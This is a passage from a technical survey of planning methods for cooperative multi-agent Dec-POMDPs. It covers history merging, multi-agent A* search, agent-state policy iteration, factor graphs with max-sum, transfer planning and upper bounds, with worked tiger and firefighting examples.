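| Last two sounds | 4 | 9.19 |
| All three sounds | 8 | 10.80 |
| Number of sounds from each side | 4 | 10.80 |

The last row is the result of exact merging, which needs no more types than a window of two sounds and loses nothing.

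Koops and colleagues combined both ideas in 2024 by merging windows that carry the same information. Merging requires care because windows drop their oldest observations as new ones arrive. With a window of two sounds, LR and RL give the same belief about the tiger now. One stage later, however, an agent that heard LR remembers R and the new sound, while one that heard RL remembers L and the new sound. If the planner had merged LR and RL, it could not tell which of these windows comes next. Koops and colleagues therefore require the beliefs to match at every step of forgetting, and they merge either all windows with the same recent observations or none of them. They prove that this merging loses no value compared with the original windows, though using windows instead of full histories may still lose value.

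Planners can also merge histories that end with the same sequence of observations if the probability of that sequence is below a threshold. Because the sequence is rare, a poor response to it reduces the expected reward only slightly.

### Searching for plans over long horizons

The method of Koops and colleagues, policy-finding multi-agent A\*, fixes one action at a time for one group of windows. Each of the $h$ stages has a budget of $L$ partial policies. Suppose a partial policy covers $\sigma$ full stages, $i$ of the $n$ agents at the next stage, and $c$ of the $|C|$ groups of the agent after them. If those $c$ groups have total probability $p$, the progress of the policy is

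$$\sigma L + i\,\frac{L}{n} + c + p\left(\frac{L}{n} - |C|\right).$$

The search discards a partial policy if it has expanded more policies than this number. Policies that cover few stages therefore drop out as the search continues, and the search is certain to reach a complete plan within $hL$ expansions. Progress also depends on $p$, because a policy that already specifies actions for the likely cases has less chance of going wrong in the rest.

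The heuristic looks one to three stages ahead in detail. It estimates the value of later stages by assuming either that the agents will see the state or that they will earn the maximum reward at every stage. These estimates are far too high, but that does little harm if they are too high by about the same amount for good and bad policies. The approach works poorly when the agents must accept a poor result now to get a better one much later, as on the small grid.

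For two robots pushing boxes over 100 stages, three quick configurations took 9 seconds in total and found a plan with a value of 2,431.4. Three slower ones took 401 seconds and reached 2,433.5. On the Mars rover problem, shortening the memory of unlikely events raised the value over 100 stages from 234.1 to 244.0. The shorter memory helped because it left a smaller set of policies, which the search could explore better within its limited budget. An ideal search could never gain from less memory.

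### Memory as part of the plan

A planner can choose what the agents remember as part of the plan, rather than fixing it in advance. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) give each agent a small number of memory values, called agent states. At each stage, a rule maps the agent's current observation and memory value to an action and a new memory value.

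With one memory value, the agent can use only its latest observation, which gives −2 in the two-listen tiger game. With two memory values, it can remember the first sound when it hears the second, so it can reach 9.19. With three sounds, it needs three memory values, because before the last sound it must know whether the first two both came from the left, both from the right, or one from each.

The algorithm improves one agent's rule at a time:

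1. It computes the probability of every combination of state, observations and memory values at each stage under the current joint policy.
2. Working from the last stage to the first, it finds each agent's best action and new memory value for every observation and old memory value, with the other rules fixed.
3. It mixes the new rule with the old one, so that the agent moves only part of the way to the new choice.
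4. It repeats these steps until the value stops improving.

The partial moves keep every action and memory value in use for a while. If the agents switched immediately to deterministic rules, some situations would never occur, and the algorithm would have no basis for improving the rules for them.

To avoid poor equilibria, the algorithm also begins with an optimistic objective. It replaces the expected value of a random reward $X$ with

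$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big], \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose $a$ or $b$. They earn 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 otherwise. If the partner chooses $a$ with probability 0.9, the expected reward is 0.8 for $a$ and −8.4 for $b$, so ordinary best responses lead to the equilibrium worth 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the two actions score 1.89 and 3.70, so the agent chooses $b$ and the pair reaches the better equilibrium. The algorithm gradually lowers $\lambda$ to 0, so that it ends by maximizing the ordinary expected reward.

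For a fixed $\lambda$, Sinha and colleagues prove that no update lowers the objective and that the values converge. In the limit, no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single stage. This is a weak form of optimality when agents have limited memory. Storing an observation helps an agent only if it uses the observation later, so it may have to change its rules for storing and using the observation together to gain anything.

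The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of memory values. The table compares the best results from five starting points, using two memory values, with those of Koops and colleagues and those of FB-HSVI, a solver by Dibangoye and colleagues that uses convexity. The last column gives an upper bound on the optimal value.

| Problem and horizon | FB-HSVI | Koops and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Upper bound |
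|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 50 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 54.1 | 101.3 |
| Tiger, 100 | 170.9 | 170.9 | 120.3 | 206.4 |
| Pushing boxes, 50 | 1,134.7 | 1,209.8 | 1,192.5 | 1,218.4 |
| Pushing boxes, 100 | – | 2,433.5 | 2,352.2 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars rovers, 50 | 128.9 | 122.6 | 126.4 | 132.8 |
| Mars rovers, 100 | 249.9 | 234.1 | 252.6 | 265.7 |

Both the optimism and the partial moves matter. With one or both removed, the algorithm never achieved a value above 772 in the box-pushing problem over 100 stages. In the tiger problem, every version without partial moves achieved the same value as always listening.

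The tiger problem also depends most on memory. Over 20 stages, the value is −31.77 with one memory value, 27.63 with two and 31.58 with three. It falls to 30.69 with four, but an agent with four memory values could ignore one of them, so the drop comes from the search. For pushing boxes over 100 stages, agents with a single memory value already reach a value of 2,228.6. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a problem with many states and observations may be easier than a small one if good policies need little memory.

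### Checking the result

The apparent value of a plan can be badly wrong, as the 17.89 in the tiger example was. The planner should therefore evaluate the policy in the original model, exactly as the agents will execute it with their limited memory. With a sliding window of three sounds, the tiger problem has only 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 combinations of state and memory at any stage, so exact evaluation is easy. If there are too many combinations, the planner can simulate the task many times and average the rewards.

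The true value shows what the team will earn, but not how much better it could do. For that, the planner needs an upper bound that it can compute over the same horizon. Koops and colleagues get theirs by revealing the state to the agents every few stages. To tighten the bound, they first reveal only the joint belief $b$ at stage $r$ and make the team choose a joint action before it learns the state. The rest of the task is then worth at most

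$$\max_{a} \sum_{s} b(s)\, Q(s, a, h-r),$$

where $Q(s, a, h-r)$ is an upper bound on the reward from the remaining $h-r$ stages if the state is $s$ and the team begins with $a$.

For pushing boxes over 100 stages, this gives an upper bound of 2,453.4, so the plan with a value of 2,433.5 is at most 19.9 below the optimum. With the QMDP bound of 2,628.1, the possible gap would have been 194.6. Upper bounds also help in judging later methods. On the Mars rover problem over 100 stages, Sinha and colleagues reach 253.9 with three memory values, which reduces the possible gap from 15.8 to 11.8.

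A large gap may mean that the plan is poor or that the bound is loose. For the tiger problem over 50 stages, the value of the best plan in the table is 20.3 below the bound. Koops and colleagues note that better policies exist with a window of four sounds, so at least part of the gap comes from the plan. Their search did not find these policies, because a window of that length allows too many candidates.

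## Using independence among agents and among types

Merging histories leaves each agent with fewer types, but it doesn't help much with large teams. If 20 agents have two types and two actions each, there are about a million joint types and as many joint actions, so the payoff table has about 10¹² entries. A planner can handle such a team only if it never writes out the full table. In a 2012 paper on structure in cooperative Bayesian games, Oliehoek and colleagues describe two properties that make this possible: agent independence and type independence.

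### Two ways to split the expected payoff

A game has agent independence if its payoff is a sum of local payoffs, each of which involves only a few agents:

$$u(\theta, a) = \sum_{e} u^e(\theta_e, a_e).$$

Here $e$ is a small group of agents, and $\theta_e$ and $a_e$ are their types and actions. A game whose payoff splits in this way is called a cooperative graphical Bayesian game. For example, the damage to a burning house may depend only on the agents that can reach it. Agents that share no local payoff still can't plan separately. If agent 2 shares one payoff with agent 1 and another with agent 3, then agent 3's actions affect agent 2's best policy, which in turn affects agent 1's.

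Type independence holds in every Bayesian game. The expected payoff is a sum of contributions, one for each joint type, and an agent's action for one type affects only the contributions of joint types that include it. In the tiger game, an agent's action after hearing LL doesn't affect the contributions from cases in which it heard RR. BaGaBaB, a branch-and-bound search method, already exploits type independence but ignores agent independence.

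Together, the two properties give

$$V(\beta) = \sum_{e} \sum_{\theta_e} P(\theta_e)\, u^e(\theta_e, \beta_e(\theta_e)).$$

The planner needs only the probabilities of the local joint types $\theta_e$, even if all agents' types are correlated. It must compute these without summing over every joint type, so the prior needs a compact description, such as a Bayesian network.

### The factor graph of a firefighting game

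The tiger problem has only two agents, so agent independence can't simplify it. The one-shot firefighting game from *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* is a better example because it extends easily to more agents.

Two agents stand near house 2, which is on fire. Agent 1 can fight that fire or go to house 1, and agent 2 can fight it or go to house 3. House 1 alone is also burning with probability 0.10, house 3 alone with probability 0.15, and both with probability 0.05. Each agent observes flames or no flames at the house it could go to, and the observation is correct with probability 0.9. An agent alone at a burning house earns the team 2, two agents at house 2 earn 3 together, and an agent at a house that isn't burning earns nothing.

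Multiplying each expected payoff by the probability of its joint type gives the contributions:

| Agent 1 sees, agent 2 sees | Probability | Go to 1 and 2 | Go to 1 and 3 | Both go to 2 | Go to 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames, flames | 0.07 | 0.239 | 0.207 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| Flames, none | 0.15 | 0.471 | 0.183 | 0.450 | 0.312 |
| None, flames | 0.19 | 0.391 | 0.263 | 0.570 | 0.632 |
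| None, none | 0.59 | 1.199 | 0.047 | 1.770 | 1.208 |

A factor graph shows which choices affect which contributions. It has one node for each variable and one for each term of the sum, called a factor, and it links each factor to the variables it depends on. Here the variables are the actions for the four individual types, labeled F1, N1, F2 and N2 (F for flames, N for none, followed by the agent's number). Each row of the table is a factor. The first links F1 to F2, the second F1 to N2, the third N1 to F2, and the fourth N1 to N2, so the graph is a ring.

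A larger version of the problem adds a third agent and a fourth house, and agent 3 can go to house 3 or 4. Each house has its own local payoff. Only agent 1 can reach house 1 and only agent 3 can reach house 4, so the planner can add house 1's payoff to house 2's and house 4's payoff to house 3's. This leaves one local payoff for agents 1 and 2 and another for agents 2 and 3. The factor graph has six variables and eight factors, four for each local payoff. Only agent 2's types are linked to factors of both payoffs.

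Each factor has four entries, for a total of 32, whereas the full payoff table has 64. The difference grows quickly with team size. For 20 agents in a row, the factors have 304 entries in total and the full table has 10¹².

### Eliminating one type at a time

Variable elimination, also called non-serial dynamic programming, finds an exact solution by removing variables from the graph one by one. To remove a variable, the planner adds up all factors linked to it and maximizes over its value. The result is a new factor on the variables that shared a factor with it. In the two-agent game, removing F1 gives

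$$f(a_{F2}, a_{N2}) = \max_{a_{F1}} \big[ C_{FF}(a_{F1}, a_{F2}) + C_{FN}(a_{F1}, a_{N2}) \big],$$

where the subscripts of $C$ say what agents 1 and 2 saw. Removing N1 gives a second factor on the same two variables. The table lists both, with agent 1's best choice in brackets:

| Agent 2 after flames | Agent 2 after none | Factor from F1 | Factor from N1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 2 | House 2 | 0.710 (house 1) | 2.340 (house 2) | 3.05 |
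| House 2 | House 3 | 0.522 (house 2) | 1.778 (house 2) | 2.30 |
| House 3 | House 2 | 0.698 (house 2) | 2.402 (house 2) | **3.10** |
| House 3 | House 3 | 0.560 (house 2) | 1.840 (house 2) | 2.40 |

The highest sum is 3.10. The planner then goes through the variables in reverse order and reads off the choices. Agent 2 goes to house 3 if it sees flames there, and agent 1 stays at house 2 whatever it sees. If agent 1 also went to the outer house after seeing flames, the value would be 3.08, because the agents would sometimes both leave house 2.

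The rows of this table are agent 2's four policies, and the planner has computed agent 1's best response to each. With two agents, elimination is therefore the same as listing one agent's policies, and it has the same weakness that the number of rows is exponential in the number of types.

More agents don't remove this weakness. The cost of elimination depends on the induced width $w$, the largest number of variables in any factor it creates, because a factor on $w$ variables has up to $|\mathcal{A}_*|^w$ entries. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that

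$$w \ge (k-1)\,|\Theta_{\min}|,$$

where $k$ is the largest number of agents in a local payoff and $|\Theta_{\min}|$ is the smallest number of types that any agent has. To see why, take a local payoff with $k$ agents and consider the first of their types that the planner removes. This type has a factor for every combination of the other agents' types, so its removal creates a factor that links all the types of the other $k-1$ agents. With two agents per local payoff, three actions and 16 types, that factor has $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, entries.

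The order of removal matters too. Suppose the planner removes types from left to right in the three-agent game. Removing agent 1's types creates factors on both of agent 2's types. Removing agent 2's first type then creates a factor with eight entries on three variables (agent 2's other type and both of agent 3's types). If the planner had treated each agent's whole policy as a single variable and kept the same order, no new factor would have had more than four entries. Splitting the graph by type can therefore make elimination slower. Here the planner can avoid the problem by removing the types of agents 1 and 3 first, but finding the best order is NP-complete in general.

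### Passing messages

Max-sum, also known as max-plus, avoids large factors by never combining them. It sends messages along the links of the graph, each with one number for every action of the type at one end of the link. A message from factor $f$ to type $v$ gives the most that can be earned on the factor's side of the link for each action $a_v$:

$$r_{f \to v}(a_v) = \max_{a_{-v}} \Big[ f(a_v, a_{-v}) + \sum_{w \ne v} q_{w \to f}(a_w) \Big].$$

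Here $w$ runs over the other types linked to $f$, and $a_{-v}$ lists their actions. A message from a type to a factor adds up what the type has received from its other factors:

$$q_{v \to f}(a_v) = \sum_{g \ne f} r_{g \to v}(a_v).$$

After each round, the planner adds up all messages to a type and picks the action with the highest total.

In the two-agent game, all messages from types start at 0. In the first round, F1 receives 0.239 for house 1 and 0.248 for house 2 from the factor it shares with F2, and 0.471 and 0.450 from the factor it shares with N2. The totals are 0.710 and 0.698, so agent 1 would go to house 1 after seeing flames. Based on the other totals, agent 2 would go to house 3 after seeing flames, and both agents would go to house 2 otherwise. These choices form the joint policy worth 3.08.

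In the second round, the factor shared with F2 also includes the value of agent 2's action when agent 1 sees no flames, which is 0.570 for house 2 and 0.632 for house 3. Its message to F1 becomes 0.839 for house 1 and 0.880 for house 2. Adding the other factor's 2.241 and 2.220 gives totals of 3.08 and 3.10, so agent 1 switches to house 2, and the planner has found the optimum. Further rounds don't change the choices.

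Max-sum is guaranteed to converge to an optimal solution only if the graph has no cycles, and the graph of this small game has one. In the second round, the total for N1 at house 2 is 3.121, although no joint policy is worth more than 3.10. The total is too high because N1 receives messages from both sides of the ring, one computed with F1 going to house 2 and the other with F1 going to house 1. The error does no harm here, but in other games such errors can lead to a poor policy or keep the messages changing indefinitely. Planners usually average new messages with old ones to steady them and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

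The cost of a round is at most of the order

$$|\mathcal{A}_*|^k\, k^2\, \rho\, \rho_*\, |\Theta_*|^{2k-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of local payoffs and $\rho_*$ is the largest number in which one agent takes part. There are up to $\rho|\Theta_*|^k$ factors, each with at most $|\mathcal{A}_*|^k$ entries, and a type belongs to at most $\rho_*|\Theta_*|^{k-1}$ of them. Only $k$ appears as an exponent. With pairwise payoffs, doubling the number of types multiplies the bound by eight, whereas in elimination it squares the lower bound on the size of the largest factor.

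Max-sum with a fixed number of rounds therefore runs in polynomial time for any fixed $k$. It can't always find the optimum unless P equals NP, because the problem is NP-hard even for two agents. Oliehoek and colleagues add that known complexity results make it unlikely that any method polynomial in the number of types can guarantee a result within an arbitrary error bound.

### Tests on random games

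The tests in which message passing beat alternating maximization and cross-entropy optimization used 1,000 random games for each setting. Oliehoek and colleagues added local payoffs between randomly chosen agents until a chain of shared payoffs connected every pair. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. In the basic setting, five agents had three types and three actions each, and every local payoff involved two agents. Each method had five seconds and 1 GB of memory per game. Max-sum, the message-passing method, ran ten times on each game, with up to 25 rounds per run.

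The other methods compared were BaGaBaB and a method for multiagent influence diagrams, which are graphical models of decisions by several agents. BaGaBaB solved all the games only when there were at most four agents, and elimination only when there were at most five. Max-sum matched the optimum wherever one of these exact methods could compute it. The influence-diagram method was much slower than the others, even though it had 30 seconds per game.

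The agreement with the optimum covers only small games with pairwise payoffs. According to the longer version of the paper, max-sum typically missed the optimum when each local payoff involved three agents. In games of up to six agents, its average payoff still did not differ significantly from that of elimination.

A further test measured how much each kind of independence contributes. With agent independence alone, each variable is an agent's whole policy. An agent with four types and four actions has 256 policies, so a payoff between two such agents needs a table of 65,536 entries. Adding type independence splits that payoff into 16 factors of 16 entries each, or 256 entries in total. Given 30 seconds per game, max-sum handled 50 agents using agent independence alone and 725 using both kinds, where memory was the limit. (The paper's conclusion gives the second number as 750.) On teams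 small enough for both versions, the solutions had similar value. The optimum could not be computed for the large games, but the payoff grew in proportion to the number of local payoffs, so there was no sign that quality fell as teams grew.

Elimination gained nothing from the finer graph and was sometimes slightly slower with it, as the bound on the induced width suggests.

The researchers also placed firefighters and houses at random in a square. All methods found equally good policies, and max-sum scaled best. But its running time still grew exponentially with the number of houses each agent could observe, because each extra house doubled the agent's number of types.

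### How dependence spreads over time

A planner can apply the same idea to a whole task if the task is a factored Dec-POMDP, in which the state has several variables and the reward is a sum of local rewards. An example is the firefighting problem with several stages, where each house contributes its own penalty and each agent can go only to the house on its left or right.

Oliehoek and colleagues proved in 2008 that the optimal Q-value of such a task is also a sum of local terms. A forward pass through a series of graphical games is therefore exact if the planner uses the optimal Q-value as the payoff. Unfortunately, the local terms involve more and more agents at earlier stages. With five agents and six houses, the groups are:

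| Stage | Agents in each local term |
|---|---|
| Last | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 |
| One before the last | 1–4, 2–5 |
| Two before the last | 1–5 |

At the last stage, only the agents that can reach a house affect its penalty. One stage earlier, agents further away also matter, because a fire they leave burning can spread to the house next door. One stage before that, a single term includes every agent, so the graph no longer helps.

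The terms stay small if agents can't affect each other's local states or observations, but many tasks don't meet this condition. The usual heuristics, QMDP and QPOMDP, don't keep the terms small because they choose the best joint action for the whole state or joint belief, so one step back from the last stage is enough to link all agents. The planner also couldn't compute these heuristics for a large team.

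### Transfer planning

Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013), in *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*, propose to keep the local terms small by decree and take their values from smaller problems. They call this transfer planning. The planner works as follows:

1. It fixes the groups of agents in advance, for example by using the groups from the last stage at every stage.
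2. For each group $e$, it picks a similar problem with only that many agents and computes a Q-value $Q^{\sigma(e)}$ for it, such as QMDP or QBG.
3. It matches the agents in the group to those in the small problem and uses the small problem's values as the local payoff:

$$Q^e(\vec\theta_e, a_e) = Q^{\sigma(e)}(\vec\theta_e, a_e).$$

4. It makes a forward pass, solving the graphical game for each stage with max-sum.

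With five firefighters, all four groups can use the same two-agent problem. In the group of agents 3 and 4, agent 3 acts as the first agent and agent 4 as the second. The planner needs to solve this two-agent problem only once, however long the row of houses is.

The sum of these payoffs counts some houses more than once, so it is not a proper estimate of the team's future reward. The two-agent problem has three houses, so the four groups contain twelve in total, while the task has only six. The middle houses count three times and the outermost ones once. The payoffs are therefore not an upper bound, and they are not guaranteed to rank joint policies well.

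The planner also needs the probabilities of states and histories, which are too numerous to track jointly in a large team. Oliehoek and colleagues store separate probabilities for each state variable and each agent's history, and multiply them when needed. In the tiger game, a similar approximation made the optimal policy appear very poor. In firefighting with two to six agents, it usually lost little or no value compared with exact probabilities, except with four agents, where it sometimes did better and sometimes worse. The firefighting tests also used a regression-based heuristic, which was numerically unstable with four agents.

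When the small problem used QBG, the plans were optimal in every firefighting problem with a known optimum, up to horizon 6 for two agents and horizon 4 for three. With QMDP, they were close to optimal. The method also matched the known optima in Aloha, where neighbouring islands send radio messages that collide if both transmit at once. The Aloha result is weaker evidence, because on three islands a plan in which each island always takes the same action was also optimal.

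The firefighting problem also showed how far the method scales:

| Horizon | Largest number of agents solved |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 750 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 |

Earlier methods for general Dec-POMDPs had not gone beyond 20 agents. The running time grew linearly with the number of agents, and memory ran out before running time became a problem. The horizon remains the main obstacle. In Aloha, each agent has three possible observations, which gives it 27 observation histories at stage 3. A local payoff for three agents then has 27³ = 19,683 local joint types. Merging histories could reduce these numbers, but the researchers left that for later work.

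### Checking plans for hundreds of agents

With 1,000 agents, there is no known optimum to compare a plan with. Until 2015, the only upper bound for such problems came from assuming the maximum reward at every stage. In firefighting, this amounts to assuming that no house ever burns, so the bound is no help in judging a plan's quality. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki, 2015) introduced a tighter bound.

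They divide the local rewards among small sub-problems, so that each reward belongs to exactly one. Let $V_c(\pi)$ be the reward that joint policy $\pi$ earns in sub-problem $c$. Then

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{c} V_c(\pi) \le \sum_{c} \max_{\pi} V_c(\pi),$$

because on the right every sub-problem can have the whole team act in its favour. To avoid planning for the whole team, they replace each term on the right with a higher value that is easier to compute. It assumes that at every step, everything outside the sub-problem affects it in the best possible way. If a row of firefighters is cut at agent 3, for example, both sides assume that agent 3 is helping them, as though it could be at two houses at once.

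This assumption is generous in firefighting, since two agents at a house always put the fire out. The bound was still useful. For transfer planning with up to 700 agents and horizon 4, the team's expected penalty was typically 1.4 to 1.7 times the penalty in the bound, and the ratio stayed roughly constant as the team grew. It is unknown how much of the gap is due to the plans and how much to the bound. Larger sub-problems give tighter bounds but take longer. With five agents per sub-problem, the tightest version took 45 minutes to compute, while a looser one that lets the agents see the state took 3 seconds.

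For Aloha over three stages, the bound was much tighter:

| Islands | Value of the plan | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −71.99 | −72.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 | −111.07 | −107.06 | 1.04 |
| 100 | −148.70 | −144.00 | 1.03 |
| 250 | −382.47 | −360.00 | 1.06 |

With 50 islands, the plan is essentially optimal. Its value appears to exceed the upper bound by 0.01 because it is estimated by averaging over 10,000 simulations.

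### When every agent affects every other

Factor graphs don't help if the reward depends on all agents at once, since $k$ is then the size of the whole team. Such a problem may still be manageable if many agents are interchangeable. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, consider teams made up of a few groups. Agents in a group have the same actions and observations, and it only matters how many of them take each action or receive each observation, not which ones. If 8 of 12 agents in a group take one action and 4 take another, there are 495 ways to assign the actions, but all have the same effect.

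An earlier approach counted actions and observations in this way, which made the model smaller. But its policies had to respond to counts of observations, so the number of policies grew exponentially with the size of the team. Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each individual policy. With two actions, two observations and two stages, an agent has eight policies, so 12 agents have $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, joint policies. If all 12 are interchangeable, only the number of agents following each policy matters, which leaves 50,388 combinations. Interchangeable agents can still follow different policies, so these combinations include the team optimum.

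In general, $N$ interchangeable agents with $J$ policies each have

$$\binom{N+J-1}{J-1}$$

combinations, which is polynomial in $N$ for a fixed $J$. Karabulut and Braun give an exact algorithm that builds policies backwards from the last stage and discards those that are never better than the alternatives. They prove that its running time is polynomial in the number of agents if the number of groups, the horizon, and the actions and observations are fixed. For small teams, such as the two agents in the tiger problem, the extra work of counting outweighs the savings.

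The horizon is again the difficulty, because $J$ grows doubly exponentially with it. With a third stage, each agent in the example has 128 policies instead of eight, and the number of combinations for 12 agents rises from 50,388 to about 7 × 10¹⁶.
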